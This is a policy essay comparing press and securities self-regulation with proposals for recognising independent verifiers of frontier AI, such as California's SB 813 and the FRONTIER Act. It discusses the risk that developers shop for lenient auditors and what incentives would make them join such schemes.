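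FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC in 1939. The law does not make FINRA requalify every few years, since the SEC can examine its rules and disciplinary decisions as they arise. If FINRA breaks the law, or fails without reasonable excuse to make its members obey it, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. Revocation is hard to imagine because thousands of firms would immediately lose their only regulator, so the SEC needs the smaller penalties to make its threat of punishment believable.

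In England and Wales, an elected politician makes the final decision on which bodies can authorise people to do reserved legal work. A body applies to the Legal Services Board, which consults the Lord Chief Justice and the competition authority, among others, and makes a recommendation to the Lord Chancellor, the government minister who decides. In 2017 the Lord Chancellor refused to let the ICAEW, an accountants' body, regulate further kinds of legal work, although the Board had recommended it. The Lord Chancellor can also cancel an approval if the Board recommends it. Before recommending cancellation, the Board can set performance targets, issue directions and impose fines.

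There is a reasonable case for giving a minister a veto over the recognition of frontier AI regulators, though such a veto would be hard to defend for press regulators. Whoever decides may need classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the decision. A veto could also make recognition another favour that developers lobby for. Published criteria and a duty to give reasons would reduce that risk but not remove it.

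Health care has the closest thing to a successful voluntary scheme. The Professional Standards Authority oversees Britain's statutory health regulators, such as the General Medical Council, and also accredits registers in occupations without statutory regulation, including counselling and acupuncture. The organisations that run these registers apply because they want the accreditation mark. By the mid-2020s the scheme covered more than 25 registers and a total of over 100,000 practitioners.

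The Authority renews accreditation every three years, with annual checks in between, and it can attach conditions. In 2021 it suspended the Society of Homeopaths, which had not met conditions about members who offered a supposed therapy for autism. A suspended register loses the Authority's mark, but its practitioners can keep working, so the Authority can realistically use suspension as a sanction. A recogniser of voluntary AI verifiers would be in a similar position, unlike the SEC, which oversees a compulsory body.

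### California's SB 813

California now has an AI-specific recognition law, but it covers auditors rather than regulators. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

The bill's first version was much closer to self-regulation. According to BillTrack50's summary, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have written safety standards, audited developers and certified models, and developers would have received some legal protection as an incentive.

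By July 2026 the bill had moved standard-setting to a state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis, describes a seven-member commission that would have published a minimum compliance standard and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for AI in fields from medicine to transport. The trade association TechNet feared a patchwork of state rules, citing a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

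Under the enacted law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an independent verification organisation is an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. An AI auditor can be a company, a nonprofit, a university or an individual. The law has no commission and no tiers of standards.

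The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending it, so the state may have no IVOs before then. An applicant will have to set out its qualifications and proposed methods. In drawing up the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO:

- can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods
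- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is free of the assessed company's control and does not depend on it operationally.

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups on standards and procedures, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

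The agency must write procedures for suspending and terminating designations. These must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. None of these leads automatically to the loss of a designation. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. The statute sets no expiry date for designations and requires no scheduled reviews like the Panel's, though the agency could add both.

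The law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and an IVO can neither make rules for developers nor punish them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law can count as evidence, but it does not settle the case. California has in effect created a professional credential for AI auditors. This is useful because, according to the same committee analysis, the lack of any framework for who may audit, and to what standard, blocked earlier audit bills. But the credential does not fill the gap in SB 53, which lets developers choose their own thresholds.

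### The FRONTIER Act's licences

A bill in Congress would require private verification for the biggest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft in June 2026 and then revised it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain an IVO, starting a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take a client.

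To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assessed.

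This finding is far more demanding than any the Press Recognition Panel makes. The Panel checks that Impress has a code and a fair procedure, and does not vouch for the accuracy of members' articles. The Under Secretary would be vouching in advance that a private firm's methods were good enough to keep models acceptably safe, while methods in the field are still immature. Officials might refuse every applicant or treat the finding as a formality. The bill does allow for expert panels to advise on licences.

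The bill requires revocation in six situations. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry
- models it verified have failed to reach the acceptable level
- advances in technology have made its methods obsolete
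- it has failed to meet its other duties under the Act.

An IVO can escape revocation for a model's failure if it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The defence is fair, but it may tempt IVOs to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of.

Once licensed, an IVO would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, not just whether the company had kept its promises, and would cover risks from internal use as well as from release. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer could not negotiate the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to respond, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk,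 it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a long way from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond referral to two House committees. OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits that month (CBS News, *OpenAI backks measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026), but as of 17 September no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

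### Would developers pick the most lenient verifier?

Every member of a body like FINRA has to follow the same rulebook. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set minimum requirements, each IVO would use its own tests, and each developer would choose its IVO. The government would keep the power to punish. In such a market, no body between the government and the developers can require all developers to run the same test or penalise one for refusing.

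Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argues that competition among verifiers is the purpose of the system. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a single regulator might settle on a poor method and keep it. Competing verifiers can try different methods, while the government holds them all to one public standard and removes those whose work is inadequate.

One objection is that developers will choose whichever verifier gives them the least trouble. Something similar happened with credit-rating agencies, and there is good experimental evidence from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher.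 The researchers then had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

Fathom's "one public standard" leaves verifiers a lot of room for judgement. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could put very different values on the benefits of a model that speeds up drug research, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards. A developer could therefore get a favourable verdict from an honest verifier by choosing one that is optimistic about the model's benefits.

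This is made worse by the small number of clients. Only a handful of companies would meet the bill's spending threshold, so losing one could cost an IVO a large part of its income. The bill bars results-based pay for the separate compliance audits it requires of large developers, but leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also gives licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some immunity is probably necessary, since no insurer would readily cover a small testing firm against a billion-dollar disaster. But it means IVOs would lack one of the main reasons financial auditors have to be careful, which is the risk of being sued.

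The bill contains some real defences. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much like the spot checks in Gujarat. Developers would have to publish redacted reports, so outsiders could compare verifiers. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on how many IVOs existed and how independent they were. But revocation is a weaker safeguard than Fathom suggests. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could go years without a visible failure, and revocation would be too late once one occurred. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) similarly argues that oversight starts too late without records kept at the time and truly independent verification.

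On balance the objection is strong, but the problem can be fixed. It would help most if the government assigned verifiers and paid them from a pool that developers fund. Developers could then no longer shop among verifiers, but there would still be several of them, which would keep the variety of methods that Fathom values. Anthropic's framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, supports the change in funding. It suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer.

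SB 813 has a milder version of the problem because nobody has to hire an IVO. Its ban on payment by result helps. But the law does not require anyone to publish an audit, so a developer could commission two and advertise the more favourable one.

A single self-regulator prevents this kind of shopping, but recognition alone does not guarantee that there will be only one. The Royal Charter allows for several press regulators, and a conveyancing firm in England can choose between the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. In both cases, competition cannot push standards below the recogniser's criteria. The drawback of a single body is that developers need to capture only one regulator to capture the whole system.

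### SAFA measured against six Charter criteria

The Charter's criteria are concrete enough to apply to SAFA, with "developer" in place of "publisher". The entries below are based on press reports from September 2026, so SAFA's founders may have settled some of these points privately since then.

| Charter criterion | SAFA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An independent panel nominates the chair (2) | Unmet | The companies' own working group discussed candidates, and no report mentions an appointment panel |
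| Most board members are independent of the industry (5) | Unknown | SAFA has not announced a board |
| The budget is adequate and the funding runs for four or five years (6) | Unknown | The founders have not published a budget or funding terms |
| The body hears complaints from affected people (11) | Unmet | Complaints are not among its four reported tasks |
| The body can impose proportionate sanctions, including fines (19) | Unknown | The plan leaves its enforcement powers unspecified |
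| Membership is open to all on fair terms (23) | Unmet | The working group expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers at first |

The founders could easily repair two of the three failures by setting up an appointment panel and publishing fair terms of entry. The third, complaints, needs more thought because the people best placed to complain are a developer's own employees and outside researchers. If SAFA were a recognised press regulator, the unknowns would be nearly as damaging as the failures, because the Panel can withdraw recognition from a body that gives it too little information to judge whether it meets the criteria.

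## Why most British newspapers stayed outside

Impress regulates more than 120 publishers, which produce over 200 publications. It had about 40 publishers when the Panel recognised it in 2016, and 118 publications by its first review, according to So Cheshire's *IMPRESS confirmed as approved independent press regulator*. Most members are small, and they include local news sites, the political website The Canary, and Migrant Women Press, which covers migration. The best-known recent recruits are the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, openDemocracy and the Bristol Cable, whose arrival The Canary (2024) reported. Membership starts at £50 a year.

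No national newspaper belongs to Impress, so its uptake looks respectable by number of publications but very poor by readership. One of its more prominent members is the monthly magazine Prospect. Alan Rusbridger, who edited the Guardian during the Leveson Inquiry, explains on Impress's website that Prospect joined because Impress came closest to what Leveson had recommended.

Most of the large publishers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Its members include five national newspaper publishers, whose titles include the Sun, the Times, the Daily Mail, the Telegraph and the Mirror. According to the Press Recognition Panel, IPSO covers eight times as many publications as Impress, on a budget less than two and a half times as large.

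The Guardian and the Financial Times belong to neither body. Readers can complain to the Guardian's readers' editor, who reports to the trust that owns the paper and not to the paper's management. The Financial Times has a complaints commissioner, a senior barrister who can overrule its editors on complaints about 24 of the group's online titles. Some other publishers have no complaints system.

### How section 40 would have worked

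Leveson wanted a voluntary system, but he thought powerful publishers should not be able to "choose not to engage with independent regulation". He therefore proposed making refusal expensive in court. Parliament enacted this proposal as section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which covered claims such as libel, invasion of privacy and harassment.

The section depended on the arbitration that every recognised regulator must offer. A member sued in court over a dispute that arbitration could have settled would not normally have had to pay the claimant's legal costs, even if it lost. A publisher that could have joined a recognised regulator but had not would normally have had to pay the claimant's costs, even if it won.

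Suppose a shopkeeper sues a newspaper for libel in a claim worth £30,000 in damages, and each side spends £200,000 on lawyers. For the table, suppose also that arbitration could have settled the dispute and that the loser in an ordinary case pays all of the winner's costs, although courts usually award somewhat less.

| Rule | The shopkeeper wins | The newspaper wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs rule | Newspaper pays £430,000; shopkeeper gains £30,000 | Newspaper pays nothing; shopkeeper pays £400,000 |
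| Section 40, newspaper is a member | Newspaper pays £230,000; shopkeeper ends up £170,000 worse off | Newspaper pays nothing; shopkeeper pays £400,000 |
| Section 40, newspaper is not a member | Newspaper pays £430,000; shopkeeper gains £30,000 | Newspaper pays £400,000; shopkeeper pays nothing |

Membership would have saved the newspaper £200,000 in a case it lost and £400,000 in a case it won. It would also have given the shopkeeper a strong reason to choose arbitration, since even winning in court would have cost more than it brought in. But someone of modest means could have sued a newspaper outside the system without fear of a ruinous bill.

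The sums are illustrative but realistic. Officials estimated that section 40 might affect 126 cases a year and add between £12 million and £40 million in legal fees, or roughly £95,000 to £320,000 a case. One official warned colleagues not to rely too heavily on these figures. The Panel compares them with the £1.2 billion that part of the industry had reportedly spent on legal fees and settlements over 12 years. That comparison is fair for the owners of large tabloids but of little relevance to a local newspaper, which a single £400,000 bill could close.

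Publishers complained most about the case in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where a newspaper does nothing unlawful and pays anyway. In a letter that peers debated in 2024, Leveson denied that section 40 would "force" newspapers to pay when they won, because a judge could make a different order wherever that was "just and equitable". Judges did have this discretion, but the newspaper would have paid by default unless it persuaded the judge to order otherwise.

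Leveson also saw the rule as protection for journalists. An oligarch who wants to stop an investigation can threaten a small publisher with a lawsuit so expensive that the publisher gives in, whatever the merits of the case. Under section 40, a member could have offered arbitration, and an oligarch who insisted on going to court would have paid his own costs even if he won.

### Section 34, the incentive that survived

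A second incentive, section 34 of the same Act, came into force in November 2015 and remains law in England and Wales. It concerns exemplary damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation for the victim. A court can award them against a publisher outside the recognised system if the publisher showed an outrageous disregard for someone's rights and no other remedy would be adequate. The section protects members of a recognised regulator from these damages, with narrow exceptions.

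This has not persuaded any national newspaper to join. Few cases involve conduct that bad, and the Panel says that publishers have largely avoided the risk by settling. The ordinary rules of litigation help them settle, because a claimant who turns down an offer and then wins a smaller sum at trial can end up paying the publisher's later legal costs. The actor Hugh Grant said he settled with the publisher of the Sun in 2024 because he might have faced a bill of about £10 million even if the court accepted all his allegations.

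Large publishers therefore had long experience of using legal costs to influence opponents, and were well placed to understand how section 40 would affect them.

### Eleven years without a commencement order

Section 40 could take effect only after a minister signed a commencement order, and no minister ever did. The Panel finds this requirement puzzling, because Parliament had already drafted the section so that it would not penalise publishers until they had a recognised regulator to join. The Panel suspects that ministers wanted a bargaining chip.

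The delay made little practical difference until 25 October 2016, when Impress gained recognition. A week later the government opened a consultation on whether to bring section 40 into force. The consultation lasted ten weeks, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the Consultation on the Leveson Inquiry and its implementation*. Ministers also asked whether to go ahead with the second part of the inquiry, which the law firm Wiggin describes as covering wrongdoing in the press and the police. *Press regulation*, an article from the media scholars' association MeCCSA, reports that Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, complained that politicians were interfering in just the way all parties had promised to avoid.

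National newspapers campaigned hard for repeal. Some printed coupons for readers to cut out and send to the government, but in the Panel's view these papers did not explain what the section did. The Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto. In March 2018 ministers confirmed that they would ask Parliament for it at the earliest opportunity, but they did not introduce the bill until November 2023.

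In its impact assessment for that bill, the government argued that the press now had a stronger system of independent self-regulation and that standards had risen. It expected no unintended consequences from repeal, but the assessment did not cover what would happen to the recognition system. Ministers said in response to the Panel's eighth annual report that they had no plans to follow its three main recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*.

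During the bill's passage, some MPs proposed a compromise amendment that would have kept the protection from costs for members of a recognised regulator and removed the penalty for publishers outside one. The government defeated it. This is hard to explain if ministers objected only to newspapers paying costs in cases they won, because the amendment would have removed that risk.

The prime minister called a general election on 22 May 2024. The Media Act, which repealed section 40, became law two days later, in the hurried period when the parties agree which bills to finish before Parliament closes. Labour had been the only party to tell the 2016 consultation that the section must be brought into force, but it let the repeal through. Its spokesman in the Lords did regret that Parliament had not given press regulation enough weight.

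### Would the penalty have worked?

The Panel attributes low uptake mainly to the lack of a penalty for staying outside. This makes sense, because a national newspaper that joined Impress would have accepted outside investigations and possible fines and received little in return. Small publishers joined anyway because they value other benefits, such as advice on standards and a trustmark to show readers, but The Sun and the Daily Mail do not need a trustmark to get readers' attention.

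The campaign against section 40 also suggests that publishers expected it to harm them. However, a publisher that fears a penalty may try to get it scrapped instead of joining a recognised regulator to avoid it. News groups had known about section 40 since 2013 and still built a body outside the recognised system. Even if section 40 had come into force, they might have kept refusing to join, paid the extra legal costs, and challenged the law as a breach of their right to free expression.

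Cathcart (2017), in *A response to the Leveson consultation*, argued that nobody could call the incentives a failure before trying them, and that Parliament could consider something stronger if they failed after a proper trial. That was a fair answer to ministers who treated low uptake as a reason for repeal, since their own inaction had helped to cause it. It is weaker as a prediction that the incentives would have worked, because they were never tried.

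Because the penalty was missing, publishers had little to lose by staying outside. They say their main reason for wanting to stay outside was principle.

### The objection to state backing

The NMA, the publishers' trade body, has called state-backed regulation "anathema to a free press". When the Panel recognised Impress, the Daily Mail described it as "an end to 300 years of press freedom", which Inforrm quotes as typical of the hostile coverage. The Guardian pointed out to the Panel in 2024 that journalists, not regulators or politicians, had exposed phone hacking, and that victims were using existing laws to get justice. The Financial Times said that its own complaints system worked and that it already had to comply with a growing number of laws.

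Publishers have a serious argument for staying outside. Under the British system, a body that politicians created decides which regulators qualify for recognition, and section 40 would have used the courts to penalise publishers that preferred a different one. Publishers fear that a future government, angry about how they covered it, could increase the pressure on them. The two-thirds majority needed to amend the Charter would not have prevented this, because section 40 was in an ordinary Act that a simple majority could have made harsher.

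The Guardian and the Financial Times are the best evidence that the objection is sincere. They have much less to fear from a regulator than tabloids with a history of intrusion, which have an obvious interest in weak regulation. The Panel stresses that neither paper appears in its reports on press harm. It says that much of what they do already reflects the Charter's requirements, and it cannot see what stops them from joining except reluctance to face outside scrutiny. Another possibility is that they do not want to belong to an officially approved press, even if approval would be little burden to them.

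But publishers have not consistently opposed state involvement. In 2013 they asked the Privy Council for a Royal Charter of their own, so they were then willing to work under a state-granted instrument if they could shape its terms. British data protection law already gives official status to the Editors' Code of Practice, which IPSO enforces and editors largely write. Petley (2026) recounts in *Questions of Trust* that the NMA successfully lobbied for its members' websites to be exempt from the Online Safety Act 2023. That exemption requires the law to define who counts as a news publisher.

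The Panel replies to the publishers that setting minimum standards for a regulator is very different from regulating newspapers. In his 2024 letter, Leveson also rejected the label of state regulator, which he thought contradicted the Panel's purpose. The Liberal Democrats told the Panel that Impress's members have continued to publish difficult investigations without political interference. This evidence is useful, but it concerns small publishers, which a government would have less reason to pressure than the Daily Mail.

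Hacked Off went further, telling the Panel that, since owners had given no coherent reason for refusing, one could only assume that they were "resistant to the very principle of accountability". This is too sweeping, because publishers have given reasons, some of them good. The two sides also use the same words for different things. Hacked Off's *IPSO ties itself in knots over Telegraph complaint* describes a dispute over the Telegraph's claim that Hacked Off wants "state control" of the press. A media lawyer had complained to IPSO that the claim was inaccurate.

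Paul Wragg, a media law academic, disagrees with the Panel and thinks independent regulation should be compulsory. In *Professor Arday Tragedy* (2026), he calls on politicians to overcome their "cowardice" and impose it, starting with the Editors' Code and adding a rule against fixating on individuals without good reason. Compulsion would solve the problem of uptake, but it would also greatly strengthen the publishers' argument about state power, because a newspaper could no longer leave a regulator that it thought was under political influence.

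### IPSO as a ready alternative

IPSO opened on 8 September 2014, eight weeks before the Panel existed and two years before Impress gained recognition. It replaced the Press Complaints Commission, which the phone-hacking scandal had discredited. Publishers could present IPSO as tougher than its predecessor because they sign contracts that bind them to its rules. They pay for it through the Regulatory Funding Company, which the industry controls.

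By the time a recognised regulator existed, most of the industry already had contracts with IPSO. Leaving would have meant new rules, new costs and a public admission that IPSO was not good enough. The publishers that fund IPSO still support it. In 2024 they agreed a new five-year funding settlement, which IPSO called a recognition of the value of its work.

IPSO could have applied for recognition, so its existence alone does not explain why its members are outside the system. It said in a response to one of the Panel's annual reports that it "does not intend to seek recognition under the Royal Charter" (listed in IPSO's *News & analysis*). The Labour MP Hilary Benn told constituents in December 2025 that this position had not changed (Benn (2025), in *Press standards*). IPSO evidently sees no need for recognition, since its *10 years of regulated journalism* presents its record as "meeting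 the challenge set by Sir Brian Leveson".

The Panel says that IPSO's founders designed it in a way that could not satisfy the Charter. For example, the Charter requires a regulator's board to be responsible for its own code, but the code that IPSO enforces is written by a committee made up mostly of editors. IPSO would also need its funding company's support to make the necessary reforms. Sparkes and Chivers (2026) argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that the press executives who control IPSO deliberately raised its threshold for a standards investigation from serious or systemic breaches to breaches that are both.

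The committee's position on discrimination shows why publishers care who controls the code. The Editors' Code forbids prejudicial references to an individual's race or religion but does not protect groups. Impress's code also bars publishers from encouraging hatred or abuse of groups. Critics have repeatedly asked the committee to widen its rule. It refused, saying this "would inhibit debate on important matters" and would be difficult to apply without infringing other people's freedom of expression. The Charter would take the final decision away from editors, though it does not dictate what that decision should be.

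IPSO also mattered politically. When the government repealed section 40, it could point to a functioning body that covered most newspapers and say that the problem had been solved. Refusing to join any regulator would have been much harder to defend. Publishers could still stay outside the recognised system without IPSO, however, as the Guardian and the Financial Times did.

### Impress and the Mosley money

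Publishers also objected to Impress's funding, most of which came, through an intermediary charity, from a trust set up by Max Mosley's family. Mosley, a former head of world motor racing's governing body, won a privacy case against the News of the World in 2008 and then campaigned for stricter rules on the press. Newspapers asked why they should submit to a regulator that depended on the wealth of one of their best-known opponents.

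The objection has some merit. A regulator with a single large donor depends on that donor's goodwill, even if the donor has no say in its decisions, and the appearance of bias can matter almost as much as bias itself. The High Court accepted that the arrangement met the Charter's criteria, but that does not settle whether a newspaper should feel comfortable with it. Impress still relied on outside money after Mosley died in 2021. At its 2025 review, according to the Press Recognition Panel, Impress had agreed no new funding settlement since the previous review and was still using its existing grant. Its budget ran to March 2029.

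The Mosley money is the weakest of the five explanations for low uptake, though. Publishers had built IPSO before Impress applied for recognition. The Charter allows any number of recognised regulators, so a group of newspapers that distrusted Impress could have founded and funded another. That would have protected them from section 40 without tying them to Mosley, but no group did so.

The objection to Impress's benefactor was also partly circular. Impress needed a benefactor because fees that start at £50 could not pay for investigations and arbitration, and the companies that could have paid for them stayed away. Those companies then cited the benefactor as a reason for staying away.

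### A bet on politicians

Newspapers may have expected politicians to back down, and every step after 2013 favoured those that waited. Ministers did not sign the order to bring section 40 into force, then consulted on whether to sign it just as it began to matter, then promised to repeal the section. A publisher that joined Impress in late 2016 to escape section 40 would have taken on the burdens of membership to avoid a penalty that never took effect.

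Politicians had reasons to give way. Viscount Astor, a Conservative peer, said in the final debate that neither party's leaders would risk offending the newspapers with an election coming. Iain Wilson, a libel and privacy lawyer, told the Panel that politicians of all parties were "terrified of Fleet Street".

However, Astor and Wilson describe politicians' fears rather than publishers' expectations. There is no internal memo from 2013 in which a newspaper group decides to wait for the government to back down. All the main parties supported the Charter at the time. Few people could have been confident that Labour would abandon section 40 eleven years later, so staying outside may have looked like a clever bet only in hindsight.

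Staying outside became safer over time, and by 2018 it carried little risk. The most plausible account is that publishers at first refused to join a state-recognised regulator because they wanted to keep control of their own regulation, which some of them sincerely regarded as a matter of press freedom, and that they went on refusing because IPSO offered an alternative and no government made refusal costly. Distrust of Impress gave them another argument, but they would probably have stayed out without it.

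### The same owners in Ireland

Several of the companies that rejected state recognition in Britain accept it in Ireland. The Press Council of Ireland and the Press Ombudsman, who handles complaints first, began work in 2008. The council's members include the Irish national newspapers and the Irish editions of British ones such as the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Sunday Times.

Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 lets the justice minister, with the approval of both houses of parliament, recognise a body as the Press Council if it meets minimum requirements. The body must be independent and funded by its members' subscriptions. Of its thirteen directors, seven must represent the public interest, five publishers and one journalists. The minister recognised the existing council in 2010.

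Recognition gave the council's members a modest legal benefit. Section 26 of the Act created a defence for fair and reasonable publication on a matter of public interest. In deciding whether a newspaper behaved fairly and reasonably, a court considers, among other things, how far the newspaper followed the council's code and accepted its decisions. A publisher outside the council can still use the defence, but it has to show that it followed equivalent standards. The winner of a case does not have to pay the other side's costs.

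The Irish case is strong evidence against the claim that British publishers reject state recognition on absolute principle. The same owners joined the Irish council even though a minister and parliament recognise it directly, which in one respect puts it closer to politicians than any regulator under the Royal Charter.

The Irish case is weak evidence that a reward works better than a penalty, because Ireland differed from Britain in several ways at once. The Irish press industry designed its own council and kept a substantial minority of the seats. The council can make a newspaper publish a decision against it but cannot fine it. Irish juries had a reputation for large libel awards, which made any new defence attractive. Newspapers joined two years before recognition, when the section 26 defence was still a proposal.

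Irish newspapers also faced a threat. In 2006 the government had published a privacy bill alongside its libel reforms. Newspapers strongly opposed the privacy bill, and a credible press council gave ministers a reason to shelve it. Publishers thus had something to gain and something to avoid, and the government had not yet shown it would retreat. Later attempts to reform the 2009 Act, including a 2024 government bill to abolish juries in High Court defamation cases, cannot explain why the newspapers joined, because they came long afterwards.

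Ireland's experience suggests that publishers will accept recognition if they help design the regulator and its powers are fairly mild. Leveson would have regarded an Irish-style council as too weak. If a British government had copied it, the Sun and the Daily Mail might have joined, but the regulator could not have fined them.

### A new incentive in 2026?

With section 40 gone, the Press Recognition Panel has spent the past two years looking for a replacement. Its *10th Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2026) drew on a consultation that asked, among other things, what encourages publishers to take part and what discourages them. Totnes Pulse's *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing serious harm*, a summary by one of Impress's members, says the report found most major national publishers still outside and called for new incentives. The summary also cites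 polling in which 54 percent of people wanted a press regulator independent of both government and industry, 22 percent preferred a statutory regulator, and only 3 percent wanted one run by the industry.

These figures suggest that the public would support the recognised system if it had to choose, but newspapers do not lose readers for not belonging to Impress. Public support can put pressure on governments, but so far neither main party has acted on it.

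A limited opening came in June, when the government published a green paper, or consultation document, on the future of British media. The UK Government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* describes options for requiring social media and video platforms to make news from public service broadcasters easy to find. Ministers are also considering whether to extend this to other trustworthy news providers, which would require deciding which providers qualify.

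Greater prominence could help newspapers considerably, because more than half of adults in Britain now get some of their news through social media. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes response to the Government’s media Green Paper consultation* (2026) argues that news publishers should qualify only if they belong to a recognised regulator. This would replace the penalty in section 40 with a reward, and a publisher that declined it would lose nothing it has today except perhaps some prominence relative to publishers that accepted. The Panel has also suggested changing other laws so that certain privileges, such as exemptions from data protection rules, depend on the code of a recognised regulator.

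The green paper suggests starting instead from the Online Safety Act's definition of a "recognised news publisher", which does not require recognition by the Panel. A publisher can qualify with its own standards code and complaints procedure, so the national newspapers could get any new benefit without changing how they are regulated. If the government adopts this definition, it will lose one of the few incentives it has left to offer.

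The NMA dislikes the whole plan. Its representative Theo Bamber told MPs that it would be "very wary of any process around a Government picking winners". According to Petley, a fierce critic of the newspapers, the NMA's written response accepts only the Online Safety Act definition of a trustworthy source. In November, local newspapers owned by Reach, Iliffe and Newsquest carried a letter from Bamber warning readers that the state would gain a say over the news they see. He also argued that the plan would favour the BBC over local publishers, which is a reasonable commercial worry.

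The letter suggests that the Panel's strategy may fail. A reward works only if publishers want it, and the NMA is telling its readers that this one threatens their freedom. Some publishers might change their minds if they saw competitors appear above them in social media feeds. The Telegraph's political correspondent already raised this possibility in June, asking whether newspapers might have to sign up to new rules to qualify and calling the idea "press regulation by stealth".

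In October the Press Recognition Panel again asked what might encourage wider participation (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026). This time it also asked what should determine whether a publisher qualifies for prominence.

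## What would make AI developers join

For a newspaper or an AI developer alike, joining a voluntary self-regulator makes financial sense when

*cost of membership < benefits of membership + (chance that a penalty for staying out takes effect × size of the penalty).*

A developer that joined would pay fees, do extra testing and lose sales when it had to release a model later. In return, it might gain customers' trust, legal protection or a say in the rules. Staying out could mean a fine, a lost government contract or a weaker position in court.

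The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. They compare a leading developer with a late entrant trying to catch up.

| | Leading developer | Late entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 20 | 5 |
| Extra testing and staff | 10 | 25 |
| Sales lost through later releases | 30 | 60 |
| **Total cost of membership** | **60** | **90** |
| Benefits of membership | 40 | 10 |
| Penalty for staying out, if it takes effect | 100 | 100 |
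| Joining pays if the chance of the penalty is above | 20% | 80% |

The leading developer already has a large testing team, so membership changes little for it. The late entrant has to build one, and delays hurt it more. If the penalty for not joining is certain, both companies join. If the chance of a penalty is 50 percent, only the leading developer joins, and at 10 percent neither does.

A promised penalty is weaker still if companies can join at any time, because a developer risks nothing by waiting until the day the penalty takes effect. It has a reason to join early only if admission is slow or if early members get something that later ones cannot, such as a role in writing the first rulebook. British newspapers were able to wait in this way for section 40, which never took effect.

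Companies can also lobby to make the penalty less likely, and those that least want to join have the most reason to do so. Suppose a campaign cuts the chance of a penalty from 50 to 10 percent. The late entrant stays out either way, and its expected penalty falls by $40 million. The leading developer saves only $10 million, because it would otherwise have joined at a net cost of $20 million and now stays out with an expected penalty of $10 million.

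### Compulsion

The surest way to secure membership is to bar non-members from the market. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a broker-dealer generally may not trade securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. The main exception is for firms that trade only on a stock exchange they belong to.

Congress made membership compulsory for securities dealers in 1983, 45 years after it created the system. The 1938 law left membership voluntary but let an association forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public. Dealers who stayed out lost the trade discounts that members gave one another, so most dealers with a serious business in new securities joined. The SEC regulated the remaining outsiders directly from the 1960s until the 1983 change.

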